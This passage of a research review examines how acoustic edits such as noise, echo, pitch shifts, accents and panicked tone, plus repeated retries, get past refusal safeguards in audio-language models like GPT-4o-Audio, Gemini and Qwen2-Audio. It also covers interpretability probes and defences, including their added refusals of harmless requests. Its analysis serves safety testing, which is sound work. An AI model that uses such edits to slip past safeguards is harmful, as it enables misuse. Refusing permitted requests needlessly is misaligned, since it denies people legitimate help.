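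The evidence that protection differs by accent is weak in clear recordings and somewhat stronger with an echo. Adding an echo raised the average jailbreak rate from 2.0% to 2.5% for American English, but from 2.5% to about 10% for the six regional accents. Lost words don't obviously explain the larger increase, because Whisper's word error rate with the echo was between 9% and 12% for American English and every regional accent except Kenyan. If this result holds up, people with these accents would get less protection than Americans in the same echoing room.

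The test used only one voice for each regional accent, so a quirk of that voice could be mistaken for an effect of the accent. Repeating the test with ten or more speakers per accent would address this. Using speakers who can switch between two accents would be better still, because the voice would stay the same. The copying errors may also affect the American figures, because two of the five models have identical rates with the echo and with the whisper effect.

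Models may also refuse harmless requests more often for some speakers than for others. None of the researchers discussed here break down these refusals by accent or emotion. In their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues found that ten models without added defences refused an average of 17.1% of 100 harmless requests, but they did not report results by voice. That rate is high enough that it could differ considerably between speakers.

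The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Roh and colleagues asked their five models 100 harmless general-knowledge questions in each of six languages. The models answered 90.4% correctly in English, 65.8% in Spanish, the next best language, and 58.0% in French. The test measured accuracy rather than refusals, and the researchers did not repeat it with accented English. Still, a model that often misunderstands ordinary questions in French is likely to misjudge which French questions are dangerous.

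Gaps like these can go unnoticed because tests often leave out the speakers affected. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues), a benchmark of how well speech models handle different languages and accents, describes African languages and non-native English and French accents as dramatically underrepresented in existing benchmarks. A fair test of refusals would have many speakers of each accent say the same harmful and harmless requests, and would count refusals, misunderstandings and useful answers separately.

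## Evidence on commercial voice models

Researchers can run open models themselves, but they can test a commercial voice model only by sending audio to its developer's servers. The reply comes from the whole service, which may include filters and hidden instructions as well as a model, so they usually can't tell which part refused. In published tests, single edits had little effect on GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but when testers tried hundreds of randomly edited versions of each request, both models gave harmful answers to most requests. A smaller study, which used requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, found much larger effects from simple edits. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

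### OpenAI's 2024 account of GPT-4o

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI listed audio robustness among the problems for which its safeguards were "nascent or still in development". It had seen "anecdotal evidence" that poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes made the model's safeguards less reliable. Intentional and unintentional interruptions while the model was speaking had a similar effect. OpenAI did not report how often these problems occurred.

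Besides refusal training, OpenAI ran its moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply, and blocked the reply if either transcript contained harmful language. Background noise could weaken the check on the user's speech by garbling the transcript of a request that the model still understood. Noise is less likely to weaken the check on the reply, because the reply doesn't contain the user's background noise.

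OpenAI also published results for speech without added noise. On its existing safety tests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI had trained the model on a range of voices, and it found no difference in refusals when it compared three of its own synthetic voices with 27 English voices from speakers in many countries.

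The results from Peng and colleagues agree with this. GPT-4o-Audio, the version that developers can use in their own software, gave harmful answers to 3.2% to 4.1% of requests across different accents, genders, speech synthesisers and human speakers. With 246 requests, the lowest and highest rates differ by about two harmful answers.

### GPT-4o-Audio under single edits

To save money, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio on 262 explicit and 237 implicit requests instead of their full sets. It gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the unedited explicit requests, which is two requests. A change of 0.4 percentage points is therefore one request, and the largest change under any single edit, a rise of 1.5 points, is four requests. Converted to counts, the results for the 20 edits were:

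| Harmful answers out of 262 | Number of edits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 (same as unedited) | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 |

(The paper gives two different values for the strongest emphasis edit. The table uses the lower one, and the other would move that edit from three harmful answers to four.)

Even the rise from two harmful answers to six could be due to chance. If exactly four requests switched outcome, all four would switch in the same direction by chance one time in eight. If more than four switched, some in each direction, the evidence for an effect would be weaker. The results for implicit requests were similar, with two harmful answers to unedited recordings and at most four more under any edit.

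The choice of judge affected the count of harmful answers about as much as the edits did. Automated scoring found two harmful answers among the replies to the 262 unedited requests, while the three volunteers found five, three and six in the same replies. One volunteer's count for these unedited requests equaled the highest automated count for edited speech.

### Why the 8.4% cannot be credited to the edits

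Cheng and colleagues tried 32 combinations of audio edits on each explicit request. GPT-4o-Audio gave at least one harmful answer to 22 requests (8.4%), up from two without edits. Some of that increase may come from the extra tries, since each request was tried only once unedited. The rates for the six open models in the same test were much higher, from 42.4% to 87.8%.

If the tester had played each unedited recording 32 times, about 22% of requests would have succeeded at least once, assuming the model's word choice is random and every request has the same 0.76% chance of success on each try. If instead the same two requests succeeded every time and the others never did, the rate would have stayed at 0.7%. The observed 8.4% lies between these extremes, so the edits could account for nearly all of the increase or none of it.

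A control that played each of the 262 unedited recordings 32 times would have settled this for roughly $450. Cheng and colleagues put the cost of testing commercial models at $1,000, and their GPT-4o-Audio tests used about 18,900 recordings. The estimate assumes the same average price for the control's 8,384 additional calls.

### GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash under many versions

Peng and colleagues tested a December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on their 246 requests. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

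| Test | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Written requests | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Unedited speech | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Any of 18 single edits | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Any of up to 600 versions | 65.4 | 97.6 |

With the 18 single edits, GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 14 requests, up from eight, and Gemini to 23, up from 14. These were the two lowest rates among the twelve models in this test. With up to 600 versions, GPT-4o-Audio still had the lowest rate, but Gemini had the third highest, so Gemini's result with the 18 edits was a poor predictor of its result in the longer search.

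GPT-4o-Audio could also have reached 65.4% while refusing most edited speech. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a model that refused about 99.8% of edited recordings would reach roughly that rate after 600 tries. A failure rate of 0.2% per try could still matter for a company with millions of users, because a determined user can automate the attempts.

Even with greedy decoding, some jailbreaks here may succeed by chance over repeated tries, because hosted models sometimes give different answers to the same input. This happens partly because of how servers process many users' requests together. A control that resubmits the same recording would be worthwhile here too, especially with up to 600 tries.

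The researchers also noticed that Gemini often replied with only an acknowledgement, such as "Sure". Such a reply is neither a refusal nor harmful information. A single exchange can't show whether the model would have given a harmful answer if the user had asked it to continue.

### Larger effects on technical requests

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from simple edits. The researchers, who work at the security company Enkrypt AI, tested GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They played each model unedited synthetic speech and five edited versions of it, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers.

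On general harmful requests, most of the edits produced attack success rates below 10%, which broadly fits the other studies. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, GPT-4o-Audio's rate rose from 25% for unedited speech to 74% with one simple edit. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. Each condition had about 100 recordings, so chance can't explain GPT-4o-Audio's increase of 49 percentage points. On requests about child sexual exploitation, one edit produced a rate of 63.3% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each condition had only about 30 recordings.

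Differences between the requests may explain why Cheng and colleagues found so little effect in GPT-4o-Audio. The software that generated the technical requests produces fictional scenarios, role-play and coding tasks as well as direct questions, so some requests probably contained a text jailbreak before anyone edited the audio. An edit may have more effect on a request that the model is already close to answering. The judge could also have affected the results, because a harmless technical answer can use many of the same words as a dangerous one.

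Kumar and colleagues overstate some of their conclusions. They compare GPT-4o-Audio's 74% with a 0% rate for text, but the effect of the edit is the difference from unedited speech, which already had a rate of 25%. They also write that their strongest attacks exceeded 70% on these technical subjects "across all models", although two of the image models they tested peaked at 17% to 24%. Finally, they infer that the models match acoustic patterns instead of understanding meaning, but their experiment can't establish this because it records only inputs and answers. The increase from 25% to 74% is worth testing again with plainly worded technical requests and human judges, because the low rates in the other studies come mostly from other subjects.

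### Voice models offered in 2026

OpenAI's current voice products differ considerably from GPT-4o-Audio. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version as the new default voice models for paid and free users. Both are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user's turn to end. OpenAI says it trained them to respond safely. LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists a second generation, GPT-Live-1.1.

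According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the voice model uses a separate model for questions that need web search or deeper reasoning, then brings the result back into the conversation. A refusal could therefore come from either model. If the second model receives only text, an audio edit can affect its answer only by changing that text, as in a cascaded system.

Other developers have published safety figures, but these don't isolate the effect of noise or editing. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), Alibaba reports that its model passed 92% of safety sessions with repeated questioning and targeted prompting, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. But when Alibaba grouped its safety cases into ten risk categories, its model scored higher than GPT-Realtime-2 in nine, so the comparison depends on how Alibaba groups the conversations.

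NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), whose training included spoken safety examples, refused all 520 AdvBench requests when they were presented as unedited speech generated by Google's text-to-speech software. The model is open, so outsiders can test whether it still refuses them all when the audio is edited. Much of the material for this test already exists, because Xiao and colleagues applied their edits to the same 520 requests, also spoken by Google's software.

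*VoxSafeBench* (2026), an independent study, tested newer closed models including GPT-4o-Audio and two Gemini 3 models. It found that refusal rates for openly harmful requests stayed high when the requests were spoken instead of written, and rose for the Gemini models. Jailbreaks lowered refusal rates in both text and speech, especially when they were spread over several turns. Gemini 3 Flash labelled most English single-turn attacks as unsafe when asked to classify them, but refused few of them.

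The same benchmark shows a similar gap for background sounds. GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but acted on it in only 8.3% of cases where privacy called for a different response. Gemini 3 Pro detected it in 91.5% and acted on it in 94.3%. These tests measure whether a model uses information in the sound, not whether its refusals hold up against irrelevant noise, and a safe model would need to do both.

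None of the results discussed here shows how pitch, emphasis or added noise affects refusals in GPT-Live, GPT Realtime 2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Researchers could test the last two by sending edited and unedited harmful requests through their public interfaces. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) used these interfaces to send both models synthesised speech and test whether they act on cues in the voice.

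### From audio files to live conversations

In the experiments on audio edits, researchers send the model a finished audio file. But a request spoken into a phone passes through a room, a microphone and audio software, and each can change the sound. Hard walls add reverberation, and small microphones often capture low frequencies poorly. Calling software commonly evens out the volume, suppresses steady noise and compresses the sound by discarding details that listeners barely notice.

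This processing could undo some edits. Automatic volume control may turn down an emphasised word, and noise suppression may remove a faint hiss before the model receives it. The processing could also add distortions. A rate measured with files may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for the same recordings played aloud to a phone. Researchers could test this by playing edited and unedited recordings through a loudspeaker in several rooms and comparing the answers with those to the original files.

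People also speak less smoothly than synthesisers do. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested commercial voice agents on everyday tasks with pauses, false starts and self-corrections. GPT-Realtime completed 70.0% of the tasks with hesitations and 58.8% of those with self-corrections, while Gemini Live 3.1 completed 60.0% and 35.3%. The tasks in each group may have differed in difficulty, and the benchmark didn't measure refusals. Still, a speaker who changes a request mid-sentence can change whether the model should refuse it, and single synthetic recordings rarely test this.

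In 2024, OpenAI worried about interruptions, which can't occur when a model receives one complete audio file and answers it. In the last phase of OpenAI's external testing, 65 people talked with GPT-4o in real time through its iPhone app. This was closer to ordinary use than single-file tests, but a free-form conversation is hard to repeat while changing only the sound.

*InteractionBench* (2026), which tested GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live in conversations of 22 to 24 turns, illustrates why the effect of an audio edit is hard to measure in long conversations. Its main scores exclude questions whose expected answer no longer applied because of something the system had said earlier. Differences in earlier replies could also make two conversations diverge when one begins with an edited request and the other with the unedited version. Testers would need to repeat each conversation several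 times to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation. They would also need to count silence separately from refusal, since the seven systems in this benchmark, three of them open models, failed to respond at all in 28 cases.

Finally, a provider can change the filters around a model without changing the model's name. Suppose a tester plays the unedited recordings on Monday and the edited ones on Friday, and the provider tightens a filter on Wednesday. The edits would appear to make the model safer even if they had no effect. Testers can reduce this risk by alternating edited and unedited recordings and repeating some of the unedited ones at the end.

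## What the models' internal representations show

Researchers can record the numbers an open model computes between receiving a recording and writing an answer. They have used these numbers to explain why noise and emphasis weaken refusals in SALMONN but not in Qwen2-Audio. Their plots show that edits stay easy to tell apart inside SALMONN but become harder to tell apart inside Qwen2-Audio. The plots can't show whether this difference causes refusals to fail. Experiments that change the numbers directly give better evidence about the cause, but the most careful of them used only unedited speech.

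### How t-SNE draws activations

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Qwen2-Audio has 32. At each position in the input, every layer computes a new vector of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers often compare the activations from many recordings using t-SNE, a method that plots each recording as a dot in two dimensions and is designed to place recordings with similar activations close together.

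The program first turns the distances between the original vectors into probabilities. If d(i,j) is the distance between recordings i and j, the probability that i "picks" j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers every recording k other than i. Close recordings get a high probability and distant ones almost none. The program adjusts the scale σᵢ so that each recording has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the dots around until similar probabilities computed from the plot match the original ones as closely as possible. If clips with crowd noise form one island and clips with raised pitch another, the vectors group by edit. If all versions of the same request lie together, they group by meaning.

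The gaps between islands in a t-SNE plot are a poor guide to the original distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly separated and barely separated data can produce exactly the same plot. This happens because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in t-SNE's formula by the same factor, which cancels out. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between clips with the same edit and 9 between clips with different edits. Adding 1,000 to both gives 1,001 and 1,009. Clips with different edits are now only 0.4% further apart than clips with the same edit, but t-SNE still draws two clear islands.

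Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't depict one point as extremely far from all the others, and showed that adding a single point can destroy visible clusters. So at best, a plot shows which recordings are close neighbours, but not how far an edit has moved a recording.

### Edited speech inside three models

Cheng and colleagues plotted three models' internal representations of the original and edited versions of their explicit requests. They chose Qwen2-Audio as an example of high robustness, MiniCPM-o-2.6 of moderate robustness and SALMONN-7B of low robustness. In all three, the audio encoder's outputs grouped mainly by edit, so the encoder had not removed the change in sound.

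The models differed in how fully their later layers regrouped recordings by meaning. In Qwen2-Audio, recordings were grouped by meaning by layer 8, and there was little separation between edited and original clips at the last layer, 31. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, the regrouping began earlier but was still incomplete at the last layer, 27. In SALMONN-7B, the edits stayed in separate clusters through layer 31.

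Cheng and colleagues infer that the layers of robust models gradually cancel the edit, so that the models treat the recording like the original. They attribute SALMONN-7B's vulnerability to its lasting clusters. Separate plots for each type of edit show the same pattern, as do plots made with UMAP, another projection method. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one plot, though UMAP also works from near neighbours and can distort data in similar ways.

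The inference is plausible, but Qwen2-Audio can't be cancelling every edit completely, because edited and unedited requests would then get the same answers. Most single edits lowered its rate of harmful answers by more than chance would explain. In *JALMBench*, which used greedy decoding, at least 66 of 246 requests switched to a harmful answer after an edit. Some trace of the edit must therefore reach the output, even though t-SNE could easily fail to show it. Cheng and colleagues propose that combining edits may overwhelm the normalisation, but the switches in *JALMBench* happened with one edit at a time.

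In SALMONN-7B, intonation edits also stayed in separate clusters, but they lowered the attack success rate by 25 to 28 percentage points, while noise raised it. A separate cluster may mean that an edit can influence the answer, but it does not predict whether the model will refuse more or less often.

The merging in Qwen2-Audio's last layer could be a result of its refusals. At the final position of the input, the last layer's vector determines the first word of the answer. If a model starts most refusals with the same word, the recordings it refuses will have similar vectors there, however they sound. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they used this position. This explanation works less well for layer 8, which is far from the output.

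A measurement on the full vectors would be more informative than a plot. The silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues use, compares a recording's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

silhouette score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The separation score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation. Researchers could group the recordings by edit and calculate the score at each layer in all eight open models, then check whether models that separate the edits more also change their answers more. SALMONN-13B would be a useful case because it reacts to the intonation edit quite differently from SALMONN-7B.

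### Discrete tokens and refusals learned from text

Peng and colleagues used t-SNE to examine whether refusals learned from text carry over to speech. They plotted last-layer representations of harmful requests, harmless rewrites of those requests, and harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, each in written and spoken form. They did not plot edited audio or other layers.

In LLaMA-Omni, the representations of written requests separated by type, but those of spoken requests all fell into one cluster. The attack success rate was 9.6% for writing and 58.9% for speech, which is consistent with the model barely distinguishing harmful speech from harmless speech. Qwen2-Audio kept the types of spoken request apart, and its rates were 6.9% for writing and 7.3% for speech. In GLM-4-Voice, written and spoken requests overlapped, and the rates were 18.7% and 19.5%.

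Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture is decisive. In their view, text safety carries over to speech when a model converts speech to discrete tokens and its developers mix those tokens with text during training. They say that continuous features fail to do this unless developers correct the problem. But their results for all ten open models, in per cent, don't show that pattern:

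| Model | Sound passed on as | Written | Spoken | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous features | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous features | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous features | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| DiVA | Continuous features | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous features | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous features | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
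| SALMONN-13B | Continuous features | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7 | 19.5 or 26.4 | +0.8 or +7.7 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |

Five of the seven models with continuous features had nearly the same rate for speech as for text. Spirit LM uses discrete tokens and mixes them with text, which should help, according to the theory, but its speech and text rates differ by 28.9 points, perhaps because it understands speech poorly.

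The GLM-4-Voice result is uncertain because the paper gives two different rates of harmful answers for what should be the same spoken recordings, and the discussion of architecture uses the lower one. Each rate is consistent with the average in its own table, so the discrepancy is probably not a simple misprint. The higher rate is closer to the model's results with other English voices, which range from 24.8% to 32.5%. Depending on which rate is correct, the number of harmful answers to written and spoken requests differs by either two or 19 out of 246. If it is 19, GLM-4-Voice's refusals carried over from text to speech less well than those of most models with continuous features.

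Representing audio as discrete tokens did not clearly protect models against audio edits. When testers tried 18 edits on each request, the three models that use discrete tokens gave harmful answers to 61.0% to 91.1% of requests, while four of the seven that use continuous features did so for fewer than 60%.

Comparing LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the three also differ in language model, training data and safety training. LLaMA-Omni and DiVA are a closer match. Both use continuous features from the same version of the Whisper speech recogniser and a Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters, but their rates for speech were 58.9% and 7.7%. Their adapters and training differ, and those differences probably matter more here than the use of continuous features. To test the effect of continuous features, researchers would have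 to train two versions of one model on the same data, one with discrete tokens and one without.

### Unfamiliar sound, weak transfer or misheard words

An audio edit may cause a model to miss the word that would have led it to refuse a request. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) reports evidence that speech models depend on something like an internal transcript. Billa used a "logit lens", which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last, and found words from the recording appearing inside the language model. He also erased the information that predicts the text and found that the models needed it to do their tasks. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as sorting news by topic, and did not involve refusing harmful requests.

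Billa also found that background chatter as powerful as the speech reduced end-to-end models' accuracy by 3.9 to 12.7 points on two tasks, a larger drop than in a cascaded system built on Whisper. Loud noise can therefore impair these models' understanding of speech. But the noise that nearly doubled SALMONN-13B's rate of harmful answers was probably much fainter than any Billa tested, so misheard words are unlikely to explain most of that increase.

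Another possibility is that speech triggers the refusals learned from text only weakly, so a small change in sound is enough to prevent them. *SARSteer* offers some support, finding that adding a fixed vector to models' activations pushed them towards refusing when the vector was computed from text, but not when it was computed from speech. This result may not apply to all models, because Foo and Lee found a speech-derived vector that strongly affected Qwen2.5-Omni's tendency to refuse.

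Alternatively, the edited sound may be unlike the speech used in training, which makes the model's response hard to predict. That would fit the finding that the same edit raises one model's rate and lowers another's. It fits less well with the results for SALMONN-7B. Faint crowd noise or a modest increase in volume raised that model's rate more than an eight-semitone pitch shift did, although the pitch shift is surely rarer in ordinary recordings. This explanation is also hard to separate from weak transfer, because an unfamiliar sound may itself move a spoken request away from its written form.

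### Removing the refusal direction

Foo and Lee tested what refusals depend on by deleting part of a model's activations. They paired 588 harmful spoken requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. At each layer they examined, they averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Removing it from a vector x leaves

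x − (x · r) r

which they rescaled to the length of the original vector. To measure the effect, they compared how likely the model was to begin its answer with a typical refusal word or a typical word of compliance:

G = log(probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words)

For Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 on types of harmful request not used to compute the direction, meaning refusal words were typically about 940 times as likely as compliance words. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered G to −0.25, which makes the two about equally likely. Removing the equivalent direction where the sound enters the language model changed G by only 0.013. The largest effects in the other four models also came from the middle and later layers of the language model.

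The sound still matters, since G fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's whole output with zeros. But when applied to speech, a direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech. Qwen2.5-Omni therefore seems to use much the same mechanism to refuse written and spoken requests, at least when the recording is clean.

In their results, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at layer 8, yet removing the direction there changed G by only 0.10. A layer can therefore contain a clear difference that the refusal hardly depends on at that point. Later layers may also compensate for the removal. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered G by 6.01, although layer 15 has a large effect by itself. The clusters of edits visible in SALMONN-7B might likewise not affect its refusals.

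The direction reflects phrasing as well as harm, because the harmful requests were natural commands and the harmless ones followed templates. When the harmless requests were also worded naturally, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. In related work, *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of needless refusals, found that steering audio models towards answering harmless requests could also make them less likely to refuse harmful ones.

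A change in the first word doesn't always change the rest of the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although G fell by similar amounts in all three models. Foo and Lee say their results show where the tendency to refuse depends on this direction, but not where the model computes the refusal.

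### Patching activations from emotional speech

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) synthesised harmful requests in several vocal styles, keeping the words the same, and excluded requests with transcription errors of 5% or more. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to four of the remaining 95 requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice and to 38 when they were spoken in a panicked one. In a separate set of recordings, Qian and Li measured how far activations at layer 14 pointed along a refusal direction. The value was +0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech.

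Qian and Li then used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another. They ranked the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) and picked the one that best combined a link to refusal with a change under panicked speech. Replacing this head's activations with benign ones made harmful answers less frequent, while random replacements had little effect. They give no figures for these changes. They call the head a candidate and say that unfamiliar sound, changes in attention or a response resembling empathy could each explain the results.

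Even that modest conclusion needs an independent check. Qian and Li describe a model with 28 layers, but Cheng's team and Billa both recorded a layer numbered 31 in Qwen2-Audio. Qian and Li's results also differ greatly from what others found in the same model. Emotion barely changed Qwen2-Audio's rate in Feng and colleagues' experiment, and faster speech barely changed it in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, but a similar increase in speed raised it from 4 to 32 of 95 requests in Qian and Li's study. They have not released their recordings or code, so others can't easily explain these differences.

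Patching could test the effect of ordinary edits more directly. Researchers could take requests that SALMONN-13B refuses when the audio is clean but answers when it contains faint noise, then replace the noisy version's activations with the clean version's, one layer at a time. Because noise, tone and emphasis edits keep the timing of the speech, the positions in the two versions would line up. The layer at which patching stopped restoring refusals would show how far into the model the edit's effect had already spread.

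## Tests of defences against edited audio

Developers can defend a model by checking or changing the incoming audio, instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, adjusting its activations or training it further. Published tests on edited audio mainly cover instructions and filters. These lower the attack success rate, but repeated attempts still get past them, and the most effective instructions also make models refuse many more harmless requests. The evidence for adjusting activations or further training comes mostly from tests on optimised perturbations and other kinds of jailbreak.

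### Measuring the cost of a defence

Because a defence can lower the attack success rate simply by making a model refuse more of everything, researchers also measure the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. For *m* harmless requests,

benign refusal rate = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

where Rⱼ is 1 if the system refuses request *j* and 0 otherwise. In their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues measured it with 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, some on sensitive subjects. Their judge counted an answer as a refusal if it declined or gave no useful help, but not if it was partial or asked a reasonable question.

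They played the harmless requests without edits, so their figures don't show how often a defence refuses a harmless question asked in a high voice or over noise. A defence could do well against edited audio by making the model refuse anything that sounds unusual, without this test detecting the problem.

Attackers can also respond to a defence. Retrying a request until one version succeeds is a limited response, because the edits are still chosen at random. An adaptive attacker would work out which edits the defence misses and use those. Feng and colleagues tested random retries and recommend testing future defences against adaptive attacks.

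### Checking or changing the incoming sound

VoiceShield, a classifier built on the Whisper speech recogniser, checks a recording before the audio-language model receives it. If it flags the recording, the system returns a fixed refusal. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield with ten models. With 20 signal edits per request, the average attack success rate fell only from 22.3% to 18.9%. With 20 voice variations, most of them translations, the rate fell from 45.8% to 44.1%. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%.

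Edits may not be the main reason for this weak result. VoiceShield blocked about 40 of the 200 unedited requests, 100 of them harmful. Voxtral-Small refused 14 harmless requests with the filter in place, so the filter probably blocked about 14 harmless requests and 26 harmful ones. If so, it let through roughly three quarters of the harmful requests even in clear, unedited speech. It lowered the success rate of text jailbreaks read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%, so it seems to react mainly to suspicious wording.

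With the filter, Phi-4-Multimodal's success rate under signal edits rose from 13% to 15%. Blocking recordings can't cause an increase, so some answers or verdicts must have varied between runs. Differences of one or two requests in this comparison therefore mean little.

Other defences alter the recording. Peri and colleagues (2024) added random white noise to disrupt optimised perturbations, which depend on small, precise changes to the sound. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) say in *SPIRIT* that adding noise inevitably makes the model perform worse. It could also make a model less safe with ordinary speech, since white noise alone made SALMONN-13B give harmful answers far more often.

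ALMGuard, which Jin, Cao and colleagues presented in 2025, defends a model with a computed perturbation. According to Feng and colleagues, the perturbation changes selected frequency bands of the mel-spectrogram to activate the model's existing safety behaviour while barely affecting the meaning of the speech. A strong edit to the same bands might interfere with the perturbation, and tests with pitch shifts and noise could show whether it does.

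A system can also transcribe the recording and give the model only the text, as cascaded systems do. This should work well against mild edits like those of Feng and colleagues, which left nearly all the words recognisable. But it gives up the main advantage of an end-to-end model, and it can't make a model refuse harmful words that the transcript reproduces correctly.

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, argue that filters need to consider more than the transcript. They say that text prompts read aloud cannot test whether a filter does so, because a text filter could catch the same content. They also see problems with using a general audio-language model as the filter, including its cost, its sensitivity to prompt wording and its reliance on safety categories designed for text. Their argument supports building filters for audio, but it does not show that such filters would withstand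 changes in pitch or noise.

### Telling the model to refuse

Cheng and colleagues synthesised a spoken sentence telling the model to refuse harmful requests and placed it before each recording, with one second of silence in between. They left the instruction unedited and tested it with the original and all 20 edited versions of both explicit and implicit requests. The instruction lowered the attack success rate in every model they evaluated, but they describe the remaining rates as "concerningly high".

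Cheng and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so part of the improvement may have come from the models refusing more of everything. They also did not test a neutral sentence, such as one about the weather, in place of the instruction. Any extra speech makes the recording longer and could change some answers, so this comparison would show how much of the effect came from the instruction's meaning.

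Feng and colleagues gave the models a typed instruction to refuse practical help with harmful acts but answer harmless requests normally, even on sensitive subjects. The attack success rate fell from 22.3% to 2.2% under signal edits and from 45.8% to 9.8% under voice variations. But the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%.

The increase in benign refusals differed greatly between models. In MiDashengLM-7B, attack success under signal edits fell from 37% to 7%, while benign refusals rose only from 5% to 14%. In Audio Flamingo 3, attack success fell from 62% to 1%, but benign refusals rose from 6% to 53%. In MOSS-Audio-4B, both rates rose under voice variations, attack success from 12% to 22% and benign refusals from 56% to 75%.

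An attacker who knows about the instruction could reword the request instead of editing its sound. With the instruction in place, the most effective rewording method in the comparison still succeeded on 9.7% of requests, more than four times the rate for signal edits.

### An example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests

Suppose a service uses a model with the average rates from this comparison. It receives 100 harmful requests, each tried in 20 signal-edited versions, and 100 harmless requests, each asked once without edits. The expected numbers of requests are:

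| Outcome | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed at least once | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmless requests answered | 82.9 | 69.3 | 53.9 |

The instruction stops about 20 harmful requests and causes 29 additional refusals of harmless ones, or about 1.4 for every harmful request stopped. VoiceShield stops 3.4 harmful requests and causes 13.6 additional refusals of harmless ones, or four for every harmful request stopped. The instruction is more efficient here, although it causes more refusals of harmless requests in total.

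Real services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If a service received 9,900 harmless requests for every 100 harmful ones, the instruction would still stop about 20 harmful requests but would refuse about 2,870 additional harmless ones, or over 140 for each harmful request stopped. The actual number of harmless requests refused would probably be lower, because most everyday questions are further from harmful subjects than many of the questions in this test.

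*SARSteer* reports an experiment that shows how much the choice of harmless requests matters. Its authors paired harmful spoken requests with harmless ones that used similar words, and also tested Qwen2-Audio on a collection of general audio questions. They tried two typed safety instructions, AdaShield and one from a paper called *FigStep*, both originally designed for models that accept images. The refusal rates, in per cent, were:

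| Instruction | Harmful requests | Similar harmless requests | General audio questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| AdaShield | 75.6 | 36.0 | 2.8 |
| FigStep | 90.0 | 63.6 | 2.6 |

AdaShield raised refusals by 13.6 points for harmful requests and by 14.4 points for similar harmless ones. The increase was under two points for general questions, so a test with only those questions would have missed most of the added refusals of harmless requests. The experiment used unedited recordings.

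The same paper combines the two kinds of error in a balanced refusal rate:

balanced refusal rate = (share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered) / 2

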